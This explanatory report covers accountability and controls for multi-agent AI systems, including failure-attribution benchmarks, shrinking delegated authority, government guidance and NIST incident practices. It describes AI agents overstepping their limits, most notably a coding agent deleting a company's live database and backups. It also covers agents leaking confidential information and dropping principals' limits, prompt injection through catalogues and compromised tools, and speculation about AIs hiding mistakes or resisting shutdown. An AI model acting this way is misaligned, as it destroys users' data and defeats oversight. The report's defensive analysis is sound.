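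Researchers mostly propose adding similar controls to the agents themselves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends a fixed risk budget for each agent, independent monitoring and records that investigators can use after a trade. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* finds that existing agents consider risk but rarely enforce limits on it, just as Knight failed to enforce its $2 million limit. One system, TradingAgents, took over four minutes to reach a decision. Knight was losing about $40 million every four minutes, so an emergency stop can't wait for the agent to decide.

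The same paper recommends that when many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should halt instead of selling its holdings. Otherwise one agent's sales could lower the price enough to push the next agent over its own limit. The paper also points out that an attacker can inject content into the information the controls rely on, a problem older algorithms didn't have.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a stricter check, which requires a computer to prove that an order satisfies the limits before it is sent. The paper presents the market access rule as a response to Knight, although the rule was already in force at the time. A proof would ensure that software applied the limit correctly, but not that the limit was sensible. For example, the check would have approved any order within Citigroup's $2 billion limit per stock.

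### What carries over to other agents

Outside finance, the comparison is weaker for three reasons. First, brokers are registered gatekeepers. A regulator can reach every customer's program by requiring checks from at most a few thousand brokers. An agent that sends e-mails or posts on a website usually does not go through a firm with a comparable duty, and most guidance for its operator is voluntary. Payments come closest, because a bank or payment service could refuse a transfer above a set amount. The payment cap proposed in *AgentValve* would work much like a broker's credit limit.

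Orders also have a fixed format, so software can compare a price or a number of shares with a limit. It can't easily tell whether an e-mail discloses a secret, such as the Social Security number that Jarvis gave away in the two-week security test. An operator can still limit anything software can count, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent. A cap of ten external e-mails a day would have stopped most of the roughly 300 that Claude agents tried to send in the AI Village, without software having to judge their content.

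Finally, trading losses show up quickly. Knight's managers saw the unwanted shares accumulate as soon as the market opened, but still needed 45 minutes to stop the orders. If an insurer's agents wrongly refuse Laura's claim, no account shows a growing loss, and the insurer may even save money. The operator would have to review a sample of refusals to find such errors.

The flash crash is a closer parallel than Knight for agents that belong to different operators. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) treats it as a forerunner of what could happen when AI agents trained on the same public data crowd into the same trades. The paper also cites simulations in which trading programs that learned by trial and error kept their profits above competitive levels without communicating. Limits on individual orders would not detect this behavior, because every order could comply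 with them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 2010 crash to argue that a gradual spread of AI could end in a sudden failure, since markets adopted high-speed trading over years but collapsed within minutes. The analogy doesn't show how likely such a failure is. The crash may also understate the risk from AI agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the programs of 2010 were not AI agents, and that agents would probably have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbed market, or even to disturb one deliberately.

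*From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that trading needs controls at three levels: the firm, the exchange and the regulator. It reports that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes, but it supports this with a proposal to supervise large traders more closely, which isn't evidence of how often crashes happen. The case for a level above the firm is stronger, because in 2010 the exchange could pause every program in its market at once. A site such as Moltbook could do the same for the agents that post on it. Agents that write to one another directly share no such site, so each operator can stop only its own agents.

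## Tracing who caused a decision and limiting delegated authority

Knight Capital ran its faulty program itself, so it was clear which firm was responsible for the orders. When several agents handle one purchase, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error and who is responsible for it.

Suppose a manager named Nadia wants 200 pairs of work gloves. Her agent asks a purchasing agent to buy them from "Harbour" for no more than $1,200. The purchasing agent orders them from Harbour Safety for $1,150. It then copies the bank details of another firm, Harbour Tools, from the company's supplier list and gives them to a payment agent, which sends the money to the wrong supplier.

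The purchasing agent made the obvious mistake, but software can't repay $1,150. An investigator has to find out which agent caused the error and, separately, which person or organisation is accountable for it.

### Finding the decisive error

Tracing the cause of a decision starts with the execution log, a record of what each agent received, wrote and did. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the cause from such a log. In their benchmark, Who&When, a model reads the log of a failed task and must name the responsible agent and the decisive error.

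A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the task succeed. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In Nadia's purchase, copying the wrong bank details is decisive, because with the right ones the money would have reached Harbour Safety.

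The benchmark has 184 logs from 127 systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 logs come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled, with a different team for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. The tasks are practical questions that may require web searches or reading files. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes corrected, so the labels reflect the experts' judgement of what would have happened.

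Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
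| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best results come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents, but the model found the right step less often than random guessing would. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns. In the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. This could help an operator decide which agent to repair first, but it wouldn't justify blaming that agent for a particular failure.

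### Better methods and easier tests

Newer methods trace how information moves between steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on earlier results, then follows suspicious results back to their source and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films and a second agent overlooked a film in it, so the final count was five instead of six. The map connected the three steps, and comparing the table with the second agent's reading of it exposed the error.

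On Who&When, this method identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of logs and the right step in up to 52.7%. Part of the improvement comes from newer models. When Deng and colleagues reran the original halving method with a newer model, it reached 64.1% for agents and 37.5% for steps. They also pooled all the logs, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the averages above.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the step that introduces an error from steps that pass it on. Their method selects at most four suspect steps and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. It improved on the best earlier results for finding the step that introduced the error by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs and 4.40 on the other logs. In Nadia's purchase, the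 payment agent would normally count as having passed on the purchasing agent's error.

*CoLFA* (2026) notes that methods that read a log in a single pass need little computation but are inaccurate on long, cluttered logs, while methods that search and verify need more computation for a relatively small gain in accuracy.

Deng and colleagues report much better results on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where their method found the right step in up to 80.3% of text logs. But the benchmark's makers planted an error at one step of each run, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues that can help a model guess the planted step. On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple program that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. The 52.7% is therefore probably a better guide to what an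 operator could expect with real failures.

### When no single step is decisive

Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

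One expert might blame Nadia's agent for writing "Harbour" instead of giving a supplier number. Another might blame the purchasing agent for copying the wrong details, and a third might blame the payment agent for not comparing the account with the order. Correcting any one of these steps could have kept the money from Harbour Tools. Who&When's rule would select the earliest, but only if the experts agreed that the vague name was a mistake. By contrast, In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them, so the operator can repair the least disputed faults first. They argue that earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

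In other cases, no single correction is enough. Suppose the list also contained a closed bank account for Harbour Safety. Choosing the right supplier would still have sent the payment to the wrong account, and correcting only the account number would still have sent the money to Harbour Tools. The outdated account number wouldn't appear in the log as an agent's action, because somebody had typed it months earlier.

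*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that outdated information can lead one agent to a plausible but wrong plan, which a second agent carries out faithfully and a third checks too late. Blaming an agent for this may lead the operator to fix the wrong thing.

Harm can also occur because nobody assigned a check, as with the planned power cut in Laura's insurance claim, or because many programs react to one another, as in the 2010 flash crash. Who&When doesn't cover the second case well because its definition assumes that only one agent acts at a time.

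For these reasons, investigators should treat an automatic attribution as a lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the machine's proposal separate from the conclusion a person signs. A tentative label is enough for counting minor faults, but if the result assigns responsibility to an organisation, a named person should make the decision.

### Linking an agent to its owner

An investigator also needs to know who caused each logged action. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose recording who started the run, which agent acted, which earlier step led to the action, the outcome of the permission check, any human approval, the budget before and after, and a digital fingerprint of the result. For Nadia's purchase, an investigator could use the records of earlier steps to trace the bank transfer back to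 the purchasing agent's request, and then to her own agent.

Shared credentials break this link. If all three agents use one company password, the bank's records show only that the company sent the money. An employee who knows the password could have made the same transfer. If one agent misbehaves, the operator has to change the password and interrupt the other two. With separate credentials, the operator can identify and block one agent. Even then, someone has to keep a record of who owns each agent, because a name such as "payment-agent-7" doesn't identify its owner.

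An agent's owner isn't always its principal, the party it acts for. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the owner, who keeps an agent running and can shut it down, from both the principal and the delegator, who assigns a particular task. If an outside company runs the payment agent for Nadia's employer, that company is the owner, the employer is the principal and the purchasing agent is the delegator. The employer can withdraw the payment agent's authority to pay, and the outside company can shut the agent down.

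Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner who can shut it down. A principal is responsible for an agent's behaviour while the agent has the principal's authority. Nadia's employer would therefore have to answer to Harbour Safety even if the outside company's software had caused the error, although a contract could let the employer recover its loss. Ferreira's account is theoretical, so it doesn't show how well organisations keep such records.

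### The confused deputy

A reliable identity would have exposed the impostor who took over Ash in the two-week security test, but it wouldn't have prevented the payment to Harbour Tools, because every agent in that chain was genuine.

It also doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem described earlier, in which a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

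The payment agent could make the same mistake. Suppose Harbour Tools hides an instruction in its online catalogue for agents to pay an overdue bill. The purchasing agent has no access to the bank, but it reads the catalogue and passes the instruction to the payment agent. The payment agent confirms that the request came from the purchasing agent, checks that it is itself allowed to make payments, and sends the money. It should have checked whether the people and agents behind the request had authority for this payment.

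### Authority that can only shrink

Tripathi and colleagues turn this check into a general rule, under which an agent that delegates a task can pass on some or all of its authority but never add to it. When agent i calls agent j, the call may use only the permissions both agents have, and the smaller of their budgets:

permissions(i→j) = permissions(i) ∩ permissions(j)

budget(i→j) = min(remaining budget of i, budget of j)

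Access to data and memory shrinks the same way permissions do. Both agents' restrictions apply to the call, so if either agent needs human approval for an action, the call needs it too. The call must also meet the stricter of the two security levels and produce every record that either agent requires.

The table applies the rule to Nadia's purchase, using invented permissions. In the paper, budgets mainly limit the cost of running agents, but the same arithmetic works for money spent on supplies.

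| | Nadia's agent | Purchasing agent | Payment agent | Limits on this payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Order supplies; pay listed suppliers | Order supplies; pay listed suppliers; add suppliers | Pay listed suppliers; pay anyone else; issue refunds | Pay listed suppliers |
| Spending limit | $1,200 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $1,200 |
| Human approval | None | Over $5,000 | New suppliers | Over $5,000 or new suppliers |

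The payment agent can normally send $50,000 to anyone, but in this chain it can send at most $1,200, and only to a listed supplier. The hidden instruction in the catalogue couldn't override these limits.

Nadia's agent must have permission to pay listed suppliers, even though it never contacts the bank. Without that permission, the three agents would have no payment right in common, and the gloves would not be paid for. An operator therefore has to separate the authority to have a payment made, which every agent in the chain needs, from the bank credentials, which only the payment agent needs.

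The smaller-budget rule isn't enough when an agent makes several calls at once. If the purchasing agent made three payment calls in parallel, each could receive a limit of $1,200, for a total of $3,600. Tripathi and colleagues therefore require the system to reserve money for each call before it starts. Reservations of $700 and $400 would leave $100 for everything else. The system must make each reservation in one uninterrupted operation, or two calls could claim the same money.

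These measures might not have prevented Nadia's payment from going to the wrong supplier. The rule would have blocked the transfer if Harbour Tools wasn't on the supplier list, but if it was, the $1,150 payment was within every limit. To catch the error in that case, the operator would need a narrower permission, such as paying only Harbour Safety's verified account up to $1,150 for this order. The proposed check could enforce this because it examines the details of an action as well as its type. But a narrower permission takes more work to set up, and somebody still has to verify the account.

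Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on correct information. The probability of allowing an unsafe action is at most the probability that the check receives wrong facts plus the probability that it fails when the facts are right. If the supplier list is wrong for 2% of payments and the check fails on 0.1% of the rest, the upper limit is about 2.1%, and a perfect check would lower it only to 2%.

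They compared their system with one that used only job roles and lists of allowed tools. The test had 842 unsafe actions and 1,094 safe ones.

| | Roles and allowed tools | Shrinking authority and other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Delegations that lowered security | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |
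| Actions with a complete record | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The new system interrupted twice as many safe actions as the simpler one and completed slightly fewer tasks. It let through 44 unsafe actions, which the researchers attribute mostly to wrong or missing information, such as outdated service descriptions and mislabelled documents. Because the researchers wrote both the rules and the test, the results show only that the new system followed its own rules better than the simpler one did, not how it would withstand an independent attacker. The researchers have yet to test agents that delegate in parallel, where the reservation rule matters most.

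### Agents that serve different principals

Nadia's three agents all work for one employer. If Harbour Safety used its own sales agent, the two companies' interests would partly conflict, and neither could see the other's instructions or files. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of such systems in 488 scenarios, including legal work, sales and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own isolated computer and private instructions. The researchers recorded what the agents did, whether the final result was correct and how each agent treated its own principal.

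In one scenario, a client's agent and a vendor's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks, five for each side. But while arguing against compensation, the vendor's agent broke the vendor's confidentiality rules by revealing findings about the cause of the failure, and it scored 4 out of 10 on a separate assessment of its messages. An operator who looked only at the settlement would have missed the breach.

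Errors also got past agents that had enough information to catch them. In a dispute over a $428 order, the buyer's agent reported that the parcel had gone to the wrong address. The seller's agent said the delivery postcode matched the one on the order, but its own record listed a different postcode. The agent running the payment platform held the money instead of refunding it. Across all the runs, the researchers found that agents checked each other's factual claims against a source only when the system's rules required it.

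During handoffs, agents also dropped, narrowed or broadened limits that principals had set, such as price ceilings and approval requirements. The paper calls this failure scope distortion. If Nadia's $1,200 limit existed only in the text of a message, the purchasing agent could leave it out when it wrote to the payment agent. Under the shrinking rule, software outside the agents would carry the limit along the chain.

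That rule is harder to apply between companies, because they can't inspect each other's agents. The final record may also not show whose instruction led to an action, a problem Shekkizhar and colleagues call lineage discontinuity. They recommend judging each agent separately against its own principal's instructions. Their results show which failures occur but not how often, because they designed the scenarios to provoke problems and relied partly on automatic tagging to find them.

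### Standards in use and standards proposed

Operators can use established standards to identify agents and limit their access. OAuth, which many websites use, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. A 2020 extension lets a service record the person, the program acting for them, and any earlier programs in the chain. But the service must base its access decision only on the person and the current program, so the earlier names serve only as a record. The extension also doesn't ensure that authority shrinks at each step in the chain.

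Two newer standards deal with communication. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which the Linux Foundation took over in 2025, carries messages between agents. Both are in use, but a correctly formatted message may still contain a false claim or come from an agent without authority. Tripathi and colleagues cite security research that found gaps in how the Model Context Protocol verifies where a request came from and what a tool can do. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that changing how messages travelled didn't consistently affect results. They recommend adding fields for an agent's capabilities, the source of its information and what it may disclose.

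Other parts remain proposals. Researchers have suggested giving agents digital certificates that anyone can verify, and creating naming services for looking up agents. General formats for such certificates exist, but Reid and colleagues still list standards for agent identity, on which other safeguards depend, among the gaps. The policy algebra is also a proposal, though it is partly implemented. An operator can enforce it among its own agents today, but other companies have no obligation to make their agents follow it.

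### Who should answer for the payment

Good records may show what every agent did and who owned it without settling who deserves blame. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control and foresee. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and operators may be unable to predict a harmful action, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. On this view, nobody may be to blame for the payment to Harbour Tools.

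Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling an agent "autonomous" hides the decisions people made about its goals, permissions and tasks. An agent can work without step-by-step instructions and still have no moral principles of its own.

The reply is convincing for Nadia's purchase. Confusing suppliers with similar names is an ordinary risk, even if nobody could have predicted this particular mix-up, and somebody let the payment agent send money without comparing the account with the order. The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, an organisation can agree in advance to compensate people regardless of fault.

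Medsker and Virmani also accept that often no single person controls every link in the chain. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, called this the problem of many hands. Nadia approved a vague request, a clerk left two similar names in the supplier list, an engineer set up the purchasing agent, and a finance manager decided that small payments didn't need a second check. Each can blame the others, and each contribution looks minor by itself. An operator can reduce the problem if, before anything goes wrong, it names one person to answer for the whole process. That person needs enough authority to change the process, because otherwise they are only there to take the blame.

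Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A finance clerk who has 30 seconds to approve each payment and sees only "Harbour, $1,150" is in this position. Blaming the clerk for a wrong payment would be fair only if the clerk had the time, information and power to stop it, in which case the clerk does share responsibility.

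DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, raises a different problem, which is that an AI agent has no career or reputation to protect. A purchasing clerk who might lose a job over a careless payment has a reason to check it before sending it. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off after a mistake, but this doesn't give it a personal reason to be careful beforehand. If its task rewards finishing quickly, an agent might take a shortcut even when it predicts that the shortcut will cause harm.

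One reply is that nobody expects an autopilot or a medical device to fear punishment, and that the law can hold companies liable, which gives them a reason to build safer products. DeBardeleben largely agrees but points out that liability affects an agent's action only if the company responds by adding controls before the agent acts. For example, the threat of a lawsuit leads the payment agent to compare two account numbers only if an engineer adds that check.

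Another reply is that future AI systems might care about their own reputation or survival, in which case penalties would deter them. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible but considers it risky, because such a system might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. Fear of punishment can lead employees to hide mistakes too, so it isn't a perfect safeguard for people either.

DeBardeleben proposes separating the process that suggests an action from those that approve and audit it. The purchasing agent could propose the payment to Harbour Tools, but a separate process would have to approve it, preferably using a source other than the supplier list, such as bank details that Harbour Safety had confirmed by phone.

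## Guidance for operators from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

A separate approval step for payments works only if the company running the agents has decided which payments need approval and who may give it. In 2026, agencies from Singapore and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published advice on such decisions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its guidance in January and a longer version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the other four countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May. Both documents are voluntary, unlike the market access rule, which US brokers must obey.

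### Singapore's four steps

Under IMDA's framework, an operator first assesses and limits the risks, then makes specific people accountable, adds technical controls and tests, and finally gives users the information and training they need. If a problem appears later, the operator should return to the first step.

IMDA assesses risk by separating how much harm a failure would do from how likely the failure is. Failures do more harm when an agent can read sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. They are more likely when an agent plans its own steps, reads material from outside or works with other agents.

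IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions. If an agent should not use a tool, the operator should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Dayos, an automation software company, applied the first step when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

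| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms, subject to later audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing |

Dayos treats everything in the first row as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. It can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't take back files someone copied before the audit. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees and gives no error rate.

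### Dividing responsibility

IMDA suggests that an organisation's leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. It suggests that product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set minimum protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults.

PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, divides the work in a similar way for three agents that draft parts of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, and the developers maintain the system and deal with changes to the underlying model. Subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Naming an owner in advance reduces the problem of many hands.

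The specialists could still become a moral crumple zone if they have to approve drafts faster than they can read them. IMDA recommends auditing reviewers by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they override the agents, and says a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate could also mean that the agents make few errors, so operators would also need to plant known errors in the drafts, which IMDA doesn't suggest.

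Several companies usually contribute to one agent, including the developer of the model, the makers of its tools and the firm that built the application. IMDA says that the organisation deploying the agent remains accountable for its actions. That organisation should use contracts to set terms for security, performance and data protection, and should ask suppliers for activity logs and for access keys with limited rights. If a supplier can't provide them, the operator should look for another supplier or give the agent a narrower task. A small company can rarely renegotiate a large supplier's terms, so narrowing the task will often be its only real option.

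### Testing agents together

IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together. In one of its examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each agent could pass its own tests, but the support agent would still promise some customers refunds that the revenue agent then blocks.

Tests of the agents working together should also examine what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one of them. The operator should run these tests repeatedly, in conditions close to real use, and check each step of the work as well as the final result. After launch, the operator should review the system again whenever it adopts a new model or tool, since a small change to one agent can affect the rest.

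In one case study, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, would reveal information to the wrong employees. Knovel used seven accounts and four subject areas. It logged in as someone with restricted access and asked indirectly about forbidden subjects over several messages, for example by using a property-side account to ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. It compared the answers with those given to authorised users. This method can expose a leak anywhere in the system, but it doesn't test for other kinds of failure.

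IMDA doesn't say which combinations of agents to test, how many times to run them or what failure rate to accept, which leaves the hardest choices to the operator. It also acknowledges that testing is harder when agents from different organisations interact and the tester can't see inside the other organisation's system.

### Five categories of risk

The Five Eyes guidance is more technical. It sorts risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented case.

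| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has far more access than it needs |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on old permission checks, so an attacker who controls its scheduling tool can reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs updates also deletes security logs because a malicious insider asks it to |
| Structure | Agents pass vague tasks back and forth, and later agents accept invented results as true |
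| Accountability | A payment goes wrong after several agents handled it, and scattered logs don't show why |

In the procurement case, a company wants to avoid delays, so it gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent without checking its work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a genuine, trusted agent carried out every action.

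This is another example of the confused deputy problem. Narrower permissions would have kept the attacker away from the contracts. A fresh permission check for each action could have caught a payment that nobody had authorised. Checks by the other agents might have limited the damage, but only if those agents had another source to compare with.

The categories overlap, so an operator who relies on them to choose a remedy may choose the wrong one. The agencies class the deletion of the security logs as a behaviour risk, but the agent did what it was told with the access it had. Removing its permission to delete logs would be more reliable than retraining it.

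ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to use credentials that expire when a job ends and to require human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also recommend reputation scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually. These scores are more reliable inside one organisation than on an open network, because the operator can stop agents from registering under new names.

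Their advice on voting is weaker. They suggest letting several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. They don't address shared errors, for example by recommending that the agents use different models or sources.

### How far to trust agents now

The two documents differ most on what agents should do. ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be simplified or dropped. Until security standards mature, they would prioritise containing and reversing mistakes over efficiency.

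IMDA accepts riskier uses if the operator limits them and judges the remaining risk tolerable. In one of its case studies, agents at Bank of Singapore read customers' tax and income documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. Another describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Both uses involve sensitive data, so the Five Eyes advice, read literally, would rule them out. But the bank doesn't let its agents make any decisions, and Terminal 3 keeps salaries and account numbers in protected hardware that the agent can't read, which also blocks any transfer above a preset total.

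In practice the gap is probably narrower. The Five Eyes agencies also describe safeguards for high-stakes actions, which operators would hardly need if their agents did only low-risk work. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually, and IMDA also recommends gradual expansion. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has introduced coding agents this way. From October 2025 it let only its own staff use two such agents, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It has since begun extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

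IMDA tells operators to give each agent the minimum data it needs, but one of its case studies features Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose 26 internal agents have access to as much company information as possible. The company says this helps the agents coordinate, but an attacker who gained control of one would have the same access.

### The PocketOS deletion

A data deletion at PocketOS, a small software company that mainly serves car rental firms, shows how the advice would apply to a real failure. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and within nine seconds erased the live database and all backups of its storage volume. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X as lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed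 in Writing*.

The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane and Railway both say the data has since been restored. The Five Eyes guidance came out a week after the deletion, but the first version of Singapore's framework was already three months old.

Only one agent was involved, so no handoff failed and nobody had to work out which agent was at fault. Responsibility was still spread across four companies. PocketOS operated the agent, Cursor supplied it, Anthropic supplied the model and Railway carried out the request.

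When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Those rules were in its instructions but had not stopped it, which supports IMDA's preference for limits that software enforces. The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it afterwards. IMDA warns that even the reasoning a model writes while it works may not explain its actions faithfully.

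The most direct safeguard would have been to give the agent no credential that could delete live data. The request would then have failed whatever the agent concluded. PocketOS should have set this policy, since an operator decides what its agents can access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also attributes the harm partly to giving an agent access to the live system. Such a policy has to cover every credential an agent could find on its machine, including those nobody meant it to use. It also depends on the supplier, because PocketOS could restrict a key only as far as Railway's system allowed.

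The next safeguard would have been human approval, which both documents recommend before an agent permanently deletes important data. Approval has to come first because nobody watching a screen could have stepped in within nine seconds. Railway was well placed to enforce this for all its customers by holding any request to delete a live database until a person confirmed it. Cursor could have done the same for commands from its own agent.

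Crane blames "systemic failures" at two vendors. His criticism of Railway is fair, because a single request that deletes both the data and its backups would also be dangerous if a tired engineer sent it. But the car rental firms depended on PocketOS and had no say in its choice of suppliers. Under IMDA's principle, PocketOS remained accountable to them, regardless of what it could later recover from the vendors.

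Backups stored where the agent had no access could have shortened the outage, though they would not have prevented the deletion. Neither document specifically recommends such backups, but both stress that operators should be able to reverse an agent's actions.

### Agents that belong to strangers

Both documents mostly assume that an operator knows whose agents it is dealing with. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a register of trusted agents and refusing access to all others. That suits a company's own agents and its suppliers' agents, but an insurer can't apply it to the public because it may not know when a customer's AI assistant has filed a claim.

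IMDA relies on contracts and disclosures to manage outside parties, but a stranger's agent comes with neither. IMDA also recommends telling people when they are talking to an agent, but it does not recommend the same for a company that may unknowingly be talking to one.

As a precaution, employees at Stability Solutions read messages from outsiders before they reach Howard, the company's first agent to deal with the public, and remove attacks and attempts to extract secrets. This protects the company, but it takes up much of the time an agent is supposed to save, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully employees read. The company expects to drop the check as Howard becomes more reliable.

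The guidance offers even less help to people harmed by a stranger's agent. IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for complaints, but someone falsely accused by an agent on a site like Moltbook isn't one of the operator's users and may not know who the operator is. Neither document provides a way to find the operator or obtain compensation.

### The US standards work

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on common technical standards for agents through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February. The initiative consists of support for industry-led standards, work on open protocols that let agents communicate, and research on security and identity, including interactions between agents. Its guidelines will be voluntary. They could eventually help companies deal with strangers' agents, because a company can verify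 an unknown agent's identity only if both sides use compatible systems. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on this problem.

The closest US counterpart to the two guides, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by NIST, the NSA and CISA, also appeared in October. The NSA and CISA, the US agencies for signals intelligence and cyber security, also worked on the Five Eyes guidance. "Super intelligence" here covers systems that NIST called AI in February. The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They include limiting communication between agents to intended channels, preparing ways to shut agents down quickly, and checking containment before restarting them.

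The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach the operator's limits. The PocketOS deletion, as Crane describes it, would qualify. The procurement case would instead be an ordinary cyber security incident, because an attacker directed the agent. An operator that prepared only for control incidents would therefore miss attacks that work by instructing agents.

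The practices ask organisations to set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents, and to coordinate with those parties afterwards. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has merit, because victims can use a reporting channel only after learning whose agent harmed them, and no operator has to create one.

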